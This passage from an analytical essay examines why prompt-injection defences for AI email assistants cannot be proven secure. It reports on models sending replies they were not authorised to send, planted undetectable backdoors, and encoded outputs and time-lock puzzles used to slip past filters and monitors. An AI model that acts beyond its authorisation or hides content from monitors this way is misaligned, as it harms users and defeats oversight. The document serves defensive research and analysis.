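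Other recent work makes narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an automatic solver to check whether one part of a transformer behaves exactly like a short, readable program on a stated set of inputs. It explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that findings about how a transformer handles one input also hold for a small region around that input. Its case study of using such proofs to decide which parts of a model to remove involves only 1,218 parameters, and the method does not cover replacing one token with another, which is how an attacker would alter an email.

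### What auditors gain from access

Access to the weights can make an audit much better, even without a proof. As Casper and colleagues point out, auditors who have the weights can calculate how small changes inside the model would affect its output, which helps them find failures more efficiently. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability the developer suppressed comes back.

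Access to a model's weights can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives conservative and liberal users different answers to please them. An auditor who can only query the model can collect examples of its answers, but one who has the weights can also test whether a classifier could tell the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If it could not, that would be stronger evidence than the examples that the user's politics do not affect the answers. Ye and colleagues needed the same kind of access to study how models confuse the sources of text.

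An agent's auditors also need information about the rest of the system, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. For the email assistant, this would include the system prompt, the filters, each tool's permissions and the developer's own test results. If every test attack on the assistant fails, an auditor who can only send it emails cannot tell whether the model resisted the attacks or a filter caught them, and so cannot say what would happen if an attacker got past the filter.

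*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit must include at least black-box testing, because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The two positions are compatible, since an auditor who studied only the weights would miss faults in how the assistant connects its model to its tools, while one who only sent emails would be less likely to find the rare attacks that work.

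### Flaws that full access may not reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that access to a model is not always enough to verify it when the person who trained it is dishonest. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it use a secret key to make a tiny change to any application so that the model approves it.

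If the bank can only query the model, the company can hide a backdoor in any model. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model behaves normally unless an application contains a valid signature, so finding even one application that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. Someone who examined the weights might notice that the model checks for signatures.

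The more surprising result holds even when the bank has all the weights and all the training data. For certain networks with one hidden layer, the company can follow the agreed training procedure exactly and tamper only with the starting random numbers. An efficient test could distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one only if it could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

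This also rules out some kinds of verification. If an efficient procedure could correctly certify that honestly trained networks of this type had no such weakness, it would not certify the networks with a backdoor. It could therefore be used to tell the two apart, which contradicts the theorem.

The assumptions are restrictive, because the trainer must be malicious and control the random numbers, and the networks are far simpler than a language model. This backdoor would not work if the bank supplied the random numbers and made the company prove that it had followed the procedure. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that one of the 2022 constructions gives the company no real advantage, because outsiders without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

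Later results cover more kinds of network. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but only if honest developers also scramble their finished models with a cryptographic technique that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. Their own backdoor works in networks with many layers, if the first layer is fixed and random and the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. It lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently.

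These theorems show that publishing a model's weights does not always make it possible to check the model. None of them applies directly to the model in a commercial email assistant, however, and prompt injection can work without a planted flaw.

### Access, scale and understanding

Lack of access is the easiest of these obstacles to remove, because a developer can give auditors access under a contract. Auditors could then test the email assistant better and reconstruct incidents reliably, but they could not prove how it would handle emails that nobody has tested it on.

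Scale is a harder problem. Faster computers and better tools will extend verification to larger networks, as they have since 2017, but no realistic increase in computing power will make it possible to check 10⁵⁰⁰ emails one by one. Only an understanding of the model could sort them into a manageable number of cases, so the main obstacle to a proof about a large language model is the lack of that understanding. Researchers understand only tiny models with simple tasks well enough, and they do not know whether a short enough explanation of a large model exists.

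With such an explanation, the changing environment would matter much less, because a proof could cover any email or web page. But the proof would still need a specification, and "do what the user wants" is much harder to state exactly than "output the largest of four numbers".

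## Why it is hard to say exactly what the agent must never do

The rule that mail may go only to listed addresses can be stated in one sentence and proved by checking two cases. But the email assistant's user wants a broader guarantee that no stranger can turn the assistant against them. To prove that, someone would first have to define it precisely enough to determine, for any action in any circumstances, whether the assistant may take it.

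Two messages are useful for testing a proposed specification. One is the attacker's email, which tries to make the assistant forward confidential messages when the user wants only a summary. The other comes from an employee who asks for a travel refund and truthfully says that a manager has approved it. The user, who runs the travel budget, has told the assistant to pay any refund that a manager has approved. A good specification would forbid the forwarding and allow the refund, but it would forbid the refund if the employee had invented the approval.

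### "Never follow instructions found in data"

This rule works for the attacker's email, because the request to forward messages comes from the email, not the user. It would also prevent some innocent mistakes. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email client that was told to summarise the inbox and never act on requests in the emails. When a friendly email from a colleague asked for a confirmation, the model sent one.

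OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them by default to ignore instructions in tool outputs and quoted text. It makes an exception when the user or developer delegates authority to the text, because people often want an agent to follow instructions that somebody else wrote.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to carry out the security steps on a company wiki page, where an intruder has added steps that would weaken the company's accounts. Because the user delegated authority to the whole page, the rule no longer separates the legitimate steps from the intruder's. OpenAI wants the assistant to notice that an IT department would be unlikely to ask for the added steps, and to check with the user. That is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about what IT departments would ask for, which is much harder to specify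 than where a text came from. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of indirect injections, likewise warns that trusting a source does not mean authorising every instruction in it.

The rule also does not cover the employee's remark about the approval in the refund email, because the remark is a statement rather than an instruction. If the approval were invented and the assistant paid a refund because of it, the assistant would still be following only the user's instruction.

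### "Do only what the user asked"

Users leave most of the details out of their instructions. The user who wants approved refunds paid has not listed the amounts or the account numbers, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in such details while carefully controlling side effects. A specification would have to state which details an agent may fill in and from which sources.

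*AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that examines individual tool calls, tries to draw this line by treating a call as the result of an injection if it depends on untrusted text "beyond what is warranted" by the user's task. This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how to decide what is warranted. The user's instruction to pay approved refunds warrants this payment only if a manager really approved it, which cannot be determined from the instruction itself.

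Vague permissions cause errors even without an attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user lets an agent handle one kind of request from a particular sender, who then asks for something outside that permission. Three models carried out between 29.9% and 36.2% of these requests when they had not dealt with the sender before. After the models had handled up to ten legitimate requests, the figure fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. The earlier requests gave the models examples of what the permission covered. An attacker who could influence those examples might get a model to interpret the permission more broadly.

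### "Never let untrusted text change an action"

This rule is the easiest to state exactly. If two runs of the assistant differ only in their untrusted text, they must make the same tool calls. Computer scientists call requirements of this kind noninterference. An assistant that chose all its actions before reading any email would satisfy the rule, but it could not pay the refund, because it learns about the claim only from the employee's email.

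Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, discusses the version of noninterference that protects secrets, which requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on the user's private data. An assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times breaks this rule by doing its job. Dongol also argues that an agent can be secure even when its model obeys an injected instruction. A stranger who uses an injection to obtain the free times learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

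A defence could use a weaker form of the rule and measure how strongly untrusted text influenced an action. *CausalArmor* (2026) does this for privileged actions, such as sending or writing, by comparing how much the user's request supports an action with how much untrusted passages support it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs this score from the published description and tests it on 24 specially built cases. In one, the user authorises a transfer to Alice, and the transfer is identical whether the user supplies her account number or a banking tool looks it up.

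When Alice's account number came from the tool, the score moved towards the attack end of the scale in all 24 cases, with both of the language models used for scoring. Ahad and colleagues then changed the recipient to Mallory, whom the user had not authorised. This moved the score further towards the attack end, but on average by less than changing only the source of Alice's account number had. A threshold high enough to allow every authorised action missed 75% of the unauthorised ones with one scoring model and 62.5% with the other.

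They also tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that reasons about the meaning of the text that influenced an action. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of the 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of the authorised ones. When the outside text conflicted with the request, the monitor flagged all 48. The influence of outside text on an action is useful evidence of an attack, but it cannot define one, because legitimate tasks also depend on outside information.

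### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think that defences should ask whether an action is appropriate in its context, instead of trying to separate instructions from data. They adapt contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum put forward in 2004. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

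Five parameters describe each flow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to an agent's actions, and for the refund they might look like this:

| Parameter | Question about the action | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The employee |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The holder of the bank account named in the email |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The department that pays |
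| Information type | What does the request involve? | A payment for travel |
| Transmission principle | What authority permits it? | The manager's approval, which the user requires |

On this account, many attacks give one of the parameters a false value that would make the action appropriate if it were true. An attacker might invent an approval, which falsifies the transmission principle, or write under the employee's name, which falsifies the sender. The theory therefore covers attacks that contain no instruction.

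An agent that knows all five values must still decide whether the action is legitimate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client may otherwise leave. Confirming serves the user's interests if the claim is true, but if it is false, the attacker is using it to manipulate the agent.

Contextual integrity helps a designer ask better questions than the three rules do, but it is not yet a specification. Somebody still has to write down the norms, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that these norms vary between cultures and organisations and that reasonable people disagree about them.

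### The trade-off theorem

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved that an agent might be unable to avoid mistakes even if norms settled whether each action was appropriate in each situation.

Let w⁺ be a situation in which a manager approved the refund, and w⁻ one in which an attacker wrote the same email and nobody approved anything. Let o be everything the assistant observes before deciding, including the user's instructions, the mail, any saved notes and the results of any checks. Assume o is the same in both. A policy is any rule, random or not, that assigns a probability of paying to each possible o.

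**Theorem.** For every policy, the probability of paying in w⁻ plus the probability of refusing in w⁺ equals 1.

**Proof.** The policy depends only on o, which is the same in both situations, so it pays with the same probability p in both. It therefore wrongly pays in w⁻ with probability p and wrongly refuses in w⁺ with probability 1 − p, and these two error probabilities add up to 1.

An assistant that pays 90% of the time when it sees this email will fall for 90% of the attacks and refuse 10% of the honest claims. If the operator makes it cautious enough to pay only 5% of the time, it will stop 95% of the attacks but also refuse 95% of the honest claims. At least one of the two error rates is always 50% or more, and an assistant that always makes the same choice when it sees this email will get either every attack or every honest claim wrong.

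The two mistakes may not be equally harmful. Suppose 1,000 such emails arrive in a year and 10 of them are fraudulent. A fraudulent refund costs $2,000, and refusing an honest claim costs $30 in staff time. Paying every claim would cost $20,000 and refusing every claim would cost $29,700, so paying is cheaper. With 15 fraudulent emails, refusing would be slightly cheaper. But the operator cannot rely on last year's numbers, because attackers who discover that the assistant pays will probably send more emails.

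The proof does not rely on any property of neural networks and, unlike some impossibility results about filters, makes no assumption about computing power. A human clerk or a formally verified program with only the same information would face the same trade-off. A more capable model might notice clues that a weaker one misses, but not if the two situations really do look identical.

### How a trusted check removes the trade-off

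Whether a deployment contains such a pair of situations depends on what the agent can check, what the attacker can control and which norm applies. The theorem does not prove that every deployment contains one.

Suppose managers record their approvals in a finance system that nobody else can alter, and the assistant looks up each claim there before paying. It finds a record in w⁺ but not in w⁻, so it can now tell the two situations apart. If it pays whenever it finds a record and refuses otherwise, the sum of its two error rates falls from 1 to 0. Asking the manager directly would also work, if the attacker cannot forge the reply.

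Even if the assistant checks for a manager's recorded approval, it can still be unable to tell some genuine claims from false ones. If a manager approves a claim but forgets to record the approval, the assistant cannot distinguish that claim from an invented one. If an attacker steals a manager's password, a false approval will look like a real one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that attackers can make an open-ended variety of claims, and that each check covers only some of them. They expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents become more autonomous.

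That forecast may be too pessimistic about agents with limited powers. An assistant that pays refunds needs a reliable check on approvals, but it doesn't need to verify everything else in the email. The forecast is more plausible for an agent that can take many kinds of consequential action, since each may need its own check.

### Exact definitions of security for language models

Other researchers have given exact definitions, but each definition leaves part of the problem outside it. Zverev and colleagues, who devised the test that *ASIDE* uses, turned "never follow instructions found in data" into a number. They treat a language model as a function g that takes an instruction and some data and returns a probability for every possible output. Given a task s, some data d and an unrelated instruction x, called the probe, they compare

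`g(s, x + d)` with `g(s + x, d)`

The probe is in the data on the left and in the instruction on the right. The separation score is the average difference between the two sides, over many choices of s, d and x. A model that joined the two inputs would score zero.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there are too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues instead use probes whose answers are easy to recognise. In one test, the task is to judge whether a piece of business news is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score is

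`probes answered in the instruction but not in the data / probes answered in the instruction`

Nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. A better prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, although it still answered hundreds of probes in the data. Further training raised the average score of the seven other models that the team could retrain from 37.5% to 95.5%. However, the models should have answered every probe in the instruction, and after this training they answered only 50.0%, down from 67.8%.

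This definition is exact, but it has the same weakness as the rule it is based on. An assistant that correctly followed a manual at the user's request would be scored as failing. The definition also covers only a single exchange, whereas an agent acts over many steps.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines security as a game, as cryptographers do. In one version, the developer trains a system and shows it to an adversary, who then chooses the user's prompt and the surrounding context. The system produces a result, and a function φ(prompt, context, result) returns "true" if that result is acceptable. The adversary wins if φ returns "false".

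A system may also fail when nobody is attacking it, so the definition subtracts those failures. If an assistant is guaranteed to give an acceptable result 98% of the time without an adversary, and the best adversary wins 10% of games, the adversary's advantage is 10% − 2% = 8%. A system meets the definition at level ε if no efficient adversary has an advantage greater than ε.

Definitions like this make it possible to prove how parts combine. Villa and colleagues give a proof sketch that if one system proposes results and another vets them, and each is secure for its own requirement, the combination is secure for both. But the framework takes the requirement φ as given, and they acknowledge that in complex, general-purpose systems neither correctness nor usefulness can "be algorithmically defined".

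Even a perfect φ could not always distinguish an honest refund approval from an invented one, because it depends only on the prompt, the context and the result. If these are the same in both cases, φ must accept both payments or reject both. In the trade-off theorem, whether an action is appropriate depends on the actual state of the world, including what the manager did. That definition gives the right answer in both cases, but the assistant may be unable to work out that answer. Dongol avoids writing a φ by comparing an agent with a version of itself that never obeys untrusted text, but this works only for agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text.

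### How well models judged context in experiments

Models also make mistakes when they have enough information to act correctly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails. The two emails in each pair differ in a single clause. One claims that the assistant already has permission to reply, and the other only suggests that an automatic reply would be acceptable.

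They first gave all 8,400 emails to Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers that Meta built to detect injections. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen suspicious email higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard had 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, which is not much better than guessing.

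This was a hard test for the classifiers because they were given only the email, not the user's request. A classifier trained to flag every claim of permission would do better on these emails, but it would also flag true ones.

Next, they tested whether two models would send a reply. In one condition, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the right number of replies was zero. In the other, the user asked for replies. The system prompt allowed the assistant to send mail when appropriate. SecAlign-70B is a version of LLaMA-3.3-70B with extra training to resist prompt injection. The table gives the share of cases in which each model sent a reply:

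| User's request and type of email | LLaMA-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| No reply authorised, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| No reply authorised, email claims permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply authorised, neutral email | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply authorised, email claims permission | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim made little difference, because both models often replied without authorisation even to the neutral emails. The trade-off theorem does not explain these errors, because the user's request was enough to determine the right action. SecAlign did worse than the model it was based on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have targeted recognisable attack patterns or assumed that outside text should never lead to an action.

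Neither model sent any mail when tested on 4,300 conventional injections from a public contest. But when told to flag suspicious content, LLaMA reported 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. These results cover one training method on one base model, so they are not evidence about safety training in general.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the prepared emails much better, sending an unauthorised reply in only one of 150 scenarios (0.67%). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then used the same model as an adaptive attacker. It had the target's system prompt and could make three separate series of up to 15 attempts on each scenario, with feedback after each attempt. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, and its first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. Without further changes, 92.6% of the most successful emails also worked on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

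The 96.7% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 45 attempts, not the share of emails that worked. The target also had instructions to send any reply it judged appropriate without asking the user first. This ruled out user confirmation, one of the simplest trusted checks, and a product that required it might do much better. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a low success rate for prepared attacks reveals little about how often an attacker who can revise them would succeed.

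A final experiment involved no attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for an internal task that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the message in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user added that external communication needed explicit approval, GPT-5.2 still sent the message in 12 scenarios, but the other two models never did. One clear sentence removed most of the errors, although the models still had to interpret and apply it themselves.

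### Narrow rules that can be exact

Perhaps nobody needs to specify good behaviour in general. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so it uses ordinary software to cap how much any customer can receive. The employer can state that cap exactly, even though it cannot give an exact rule for which customers deserve a refund.

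"No payments to new recipients" is another rule of this kind:

Under the specification, the software may pay only accounts that the user approved before the assistant read any mail.

Ordinary code can check whether an account number is on a list, and the proof about approved email addresses applies here with few changes. The specification does not depend on why the model requested the payment or whether the email was truthful. It can therefore hold even if an attacker controls everything the model produces, provided that the assistant cannot change the list or pay by another route.

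Under this rule, an outsider who invents an approval and supplies a new account number gets nothing. A new employee with a genuine approval must wait until the user adds the account. An employee already on the list can still get a refund by lying, but the software can limit the loss by capping what it pays each account. If the list has 40 accounts and the cap is $500 a month, false claims cannot cost more than $20,000 a month. The operator will still pay some false claims and delay some genuine ones, but can decide in advance how much fraud and delay to accept.

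Narrow rules cover only the harms that someone thought to write down. An assistant that did nothing would satisfy them all, so someone must check separately that it can still do its work. Dongol makes this point about a monitor that blocks every call.

Some harms involve no action that a rule could block. In the phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed, the attacker could succeed if the assistant merely described a fraudulent message as legitimate. An exact rule against that would have to define what makes a summary misleading, which is about as hard as defining what the user wants.

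## Why an input filter cannot prove that no attack gets through

A cap on refunds limits the damage after the email assistant has read an attacker's message. An input filter blocks or rewrites the message before the model reads it. If engineers could prove that a filter stopped every attack, the model would not need to resist any itself. Several researchers have published proofs that suggest engineers cannot prove this. Most of these proofs cover only certain kinds of filter, and one does not prove the conclusion it is known for.

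### Misses and false alarms

A filter can miss an attack or raise a false alarm by blocking a legitimate message. Most filters score each message and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

If a filter blocks every input, we can easily prove that it stops every attack, but it also makes the assistant useless. The question is whether we can prove the same of a filter that still lets the assistant do its work.

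False alarms matter more than their rate suggests, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's assistants receive 100,000 emails a month, of which 10 are attacks. The company's filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 3% of legitimate emails:

| | Attacks | Legitimate emails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9 | 3,000 | 3,009 |
| Let through | 1 | 96,990 | 96,991 |

Only 9 of the 3,009 blocked emails are attacks, or about 1 in 334. If 1,000 of the 100,000 emails were attacks, about 23% of the emails the same filter blocked would be attacks. The share of attacks in the incoming mail is called the base rate. Working out how likely a blocked email is to be an attack requires the base rate as well as the filter's two error rates. For half of the blocked emails to be attacks at the original base rate, the filter would have to wrongly block only about one legitimate email in 11,000.

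An employee who has to check 334 blocked emails to find one attack will probably stop checking carefully. The company may then raise the filter's threshold, which lets more attacks through. The usual tests don't show how many alarms would be false in a real inbox. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026) says that most evaluations measure whether the agent executed the injected instruction and whether its response remained useful.

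### When the text does not contain the answer

The simplest argument against a perfect filter needs no advanced mathematics. It has three premises:

1. The filter decides using only the text it receives.
2. Whether a message is legitimate can depend on facts that are not in that text.
3. The filter lets through some messages of this kind, because the assistant needs them for its work.

The refund email meets all three conditions. An honest employee and a fraudster can send the same words, so a filter that passes the honest claim also passes the false one. The trade-off theorem applies here too, with the filter making the decision instead of the assistant.

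The argument is sound, but engineers can sometimes change the system so that one of its premises no longer holds. For example, they could give the filter the finance system's record of approvals as well as the text, although the filter would then be doing the trusted check that the assistant could have done itself.

The second premise is also false for many attacks. In this deployment, a stranger's email is never allowed to cause confidential messages to be sent to an outsider, whatever the facts are. The argument does not rule out a filter that recognises every email that attempts this. A filter may still miss some, but only because it recognises them imperfectly.

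The third premise fails for assistants with narrow jobs. Suppose an assistant only needs to know the date that a visitor proposes for a meeting by email. A short program could accept eight digits that form a valid date and discard everything else. An attacker could still propose a false date, but could not get any other text to the model. Engineers could prove that the program enforces this limit, much as they could prove the rule about approved recipients. But the email assistant needs to read ordinary prose, so this filter would remove most of its usefulness.

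Even where all three premises hold, the argument shows only that the filter will make some errors. It gives no estimate of how many.

### Programs and coded messages

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) looked for more general limits on filters that judge a text by its meaning, whether the text is a model's input or its output. Language models read and write computer programs, so such a filter might have to decide whether a program is malicious. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program.

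Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and accept inputs of limited length. They argue that the practical difficulty remains, as it does for antivirus software. A filter can also avoid the problem by blocking every program that it cannot analyse, though it will then block some harmless ones.

Their other main result does hold for texts of limited length, but it concerns filters on a model's output. Suppose a filter must stop the assistant from sending confidential text. A capable model could encode the text, and a recipient who knew the code could recover it. Glukhov and colleagues therefore require the filter to block any encoded text that the recipient can decode if it would block the original.

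For any text x that the filter permits and any text y that it forbids, some reversible code turns y into x. If the recipient might know that code, x could be an encoding of y, so the filter must forbid x as well. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the filter must forbid either everything or nothing.

This requirement is very strict because the filter must account for every code that anyone could know. An attacker who does not know the secret in advance needs a code that works for any secret. Such a code is easy to devise if the assistant can write freely. But if the assistant can only choose one of 16 fixed replies, each reply can reveal at most four bits, whatever the code. Glukhov and colleagues discuss a similar restriction, a list of approved outputs, and accept that it makes the model less useful.

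Coded output has already occurred in practice. *Position* (2024), a revised version of the paper, describes an exchange in which GPT-4 Turbo returned harmful answers in encrypted form and other models did not recognise them as harmful. It also notes that someone can combine several harmless answers, obtained in separate conversations, into something harmful. A filter that judges each answer separately would have no reason to block any of them. But the paper states that its result about coded text does not prove that filtering a model's input is impossible.

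### Filters that are faster than the model

A filter has to examine every message, so developers usually want it to use much less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in computing power can be enough to let an attack through.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method for hiding a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation. In the best-known version, the solver squares a number, divides the result by a very large number N and keeps the remainder, then repeats this perhaps a million times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers does not help. The person who made the puzzle can calculate the answer quickly because they know the prime factors of N.

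Ball and colleagues start with any program that can write many different innocent prompts. They show that the choice of prompt can hide a puzzle whose solution is a harmful instruction. They construct a language model that finds the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, no filter that runs significantly faster than this model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

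The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that every model is like this. Ordinary language models are not built to look for puzzles in the choice of words. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses that seemed contrived have led to real attacks. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it is not evidence that today's models have the weakness.

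The theorem rules out a method that takes any model, studies it only through queries, and always produces a fast and reliable filter for it. A filter for one particular model might still work. A filter as slow as the model might also work, although Ball and colleagues ask how its developers would make sure that the filter itself was safe.

Other versions of the theorem cover every efficient filter, including slow ones, but only for models built to cooperate with the attacker. In one version, the model and the attacker share a secret key, much like the planted backdoors in earlier work by Goldwasser, also an author of this paper. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. Their theorems partly support this by showing that a filter without such access can fail, but they do not show that a filter with access would succeed.

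### The Defense Trilemma

Some filters rewrite suspicious messages instead of blocking them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a certain kind of rewriting filter cannot be perfect.

Let X be the set of all possible prompts. A function f gives each prompt a score for how badly the model behaves in response, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The filter is a function D that turns each prompt x into a prompt D(x), which the model then reads. Bhatt and colleagues consider three properties that a designer might want:

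- **Continuity:** a small enough change to the prompt makes only a small change to the rewritten version.
- **Utility preservation:** the filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- **Completeness:** every rewritten prompt is safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

**Theorem.** Suppose X is a connected Hausdorff space, f is continuous, and some prompts score below τ and others above it. Then no filter D has all three properties.

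"Connected" means that the space is in one piece, and "Hausdorff" is a mild condition that keeps different points distinguishable. For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own score, and the threshold is 0.5. The filter must leave safe numbers such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. These numbers approach 0.5, so a continuous filter must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the filter is not complete.

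**Proof.** Suppose that D is continuous and preserves utility. Let F be the set of prompts that D leaves unchanged.

- F contains every safe prompt, because D preserves utility.
- F is closed, meaning that it contains every point that its members approach. This follows because D is continuous and X is Hausdorff.
- The set of safe prompts is open, because f is continuous. It is neither empty nor the whole of X. In a connected space, such a set cannot also be closed.
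- So the safe prompts approach some point z that is not safe. Since f is continuous, f(z) = τ.
- F is closed and contains the safe prompts, so it also contains z. Therefore D(z) = z and f(D(z)) = τ, which means that D is not complete.

Bhatt and colleagues have checked this proof and about 360 related theorems in Lean, so the conclusion almost certainly follows from the assumptions. As with seL4, Lean cannot confirm that the assumptions describe a real system.

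The theorem guarantees only one failure, at a point that scores exactly τ. If the model's behaviour there is harmless, such as a polite refusal, the failure does no damage. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that a whole region of prompts can remain unsafe, but that proof requires the score to rise faster near the boundary than the filter can bring it down.

### Whether text forms a connected space

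An email is a sequence of tokens. If we measure the distance between two emails by the number of tokens that differ, any two different emails are at least one token apart, so no series of other emails can get arbitrarily close to a given email. This makes every set of emails both open and closed, and the third step of the proof fails. Bhatt and colleagues themselves give a small example of this, with only two separate prompts, one safe and one unsafe. A filter that turns both into the safe one has all three properties.

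Anyone can draw a continuous surface through the scores of a finite set of prompts, and the theorem applies to every such surface. But the point where the filter fails may lie between real prompts, where there is no text for an attacker to send. Although a language model converts tokens into lists of numbers, which belong to a connected space, an attacker who can only send email can reach only the points that correspond to actual tokens.

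Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets, which does not need continuity. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must turn two different prompts into the same one. This is because the filter turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt D(u) and leaves D(u) unchanged, so both end up as D(u).

This is true of any filter that replaces attacks with the notice "message removed", and it is not a defect. Bhatt and colleagues agree that such a filter works by losing this information. The project's page *Discrete Impossibility* concludes that any check for attacks has to happen before the rewriting, because afterwards the two cases look the same. A company that wants to investigate attacks should therefore keep the original emails.

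Most importantly, the theorem does not cover filters that simply reject messages. Changing one word can move an email from "pass" to "block", and that jump breaks the continuity the theorem assumes. *Limitations & Counter-examples*, another of the project's pages, confirms that the theorem does not rule out complete blocklists and classifiers of this kind.

The team's own experiment illustrates the difference. They sorted prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo into a grid of 82 groups, according to how indirectly the prompts asked for something and how much authority they invoked, and found that 66 groups were unsafe. The team then calculated what would happen if a filter moved each prompt towards a safer group. A filter that could move prompts by only one step on the grid left 55 groups unsafe, while one that could move them by eight steps left none. These filters were not continuous, so the result does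 not contradict the theorem. It shows how much a filter can gain by giving up continuity, although the calculation assumes perfect knowledge of which groups are safe.

The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that gentle rewriting can make every prompt safe. It does not show that a filter that blocks messages must let an attack through.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Vassilev (2026) makes a much broader claim in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, an article in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules for proving facts about arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

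The proof, as a 2025 preprint of Vassilev's article sets it out, concerns how short a computer program can be if it has to print a particular text. A program that prints a million zeros can be very short. A program that prints a million random digits usually has to contain almost all of them. For a prompt x that a policy blocks and a whole number n, the sentence that matters is:

"Every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n."

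The argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because someone can always make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one text. So the sentence is true of all but finitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose a reliable checker could confirm a proof of the sentence for some blocked prompt. We could then write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which it finds a valid proof.
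4. That program consists of fixed instructions and the number n. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program is only about 10,020 bits long, since a million can be written in 20 bits.
5. So a program far shorter than n prints the prompt, although the checker has confirmed that no such program exists. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the sentence for any blocked prompt, even though it is true of nearly all of them.

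The preprint's conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy" does not follow from this. The sentence that nobody can prove is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or whether the filter will stop it. The policy also already blocks the prompt in that sentence.

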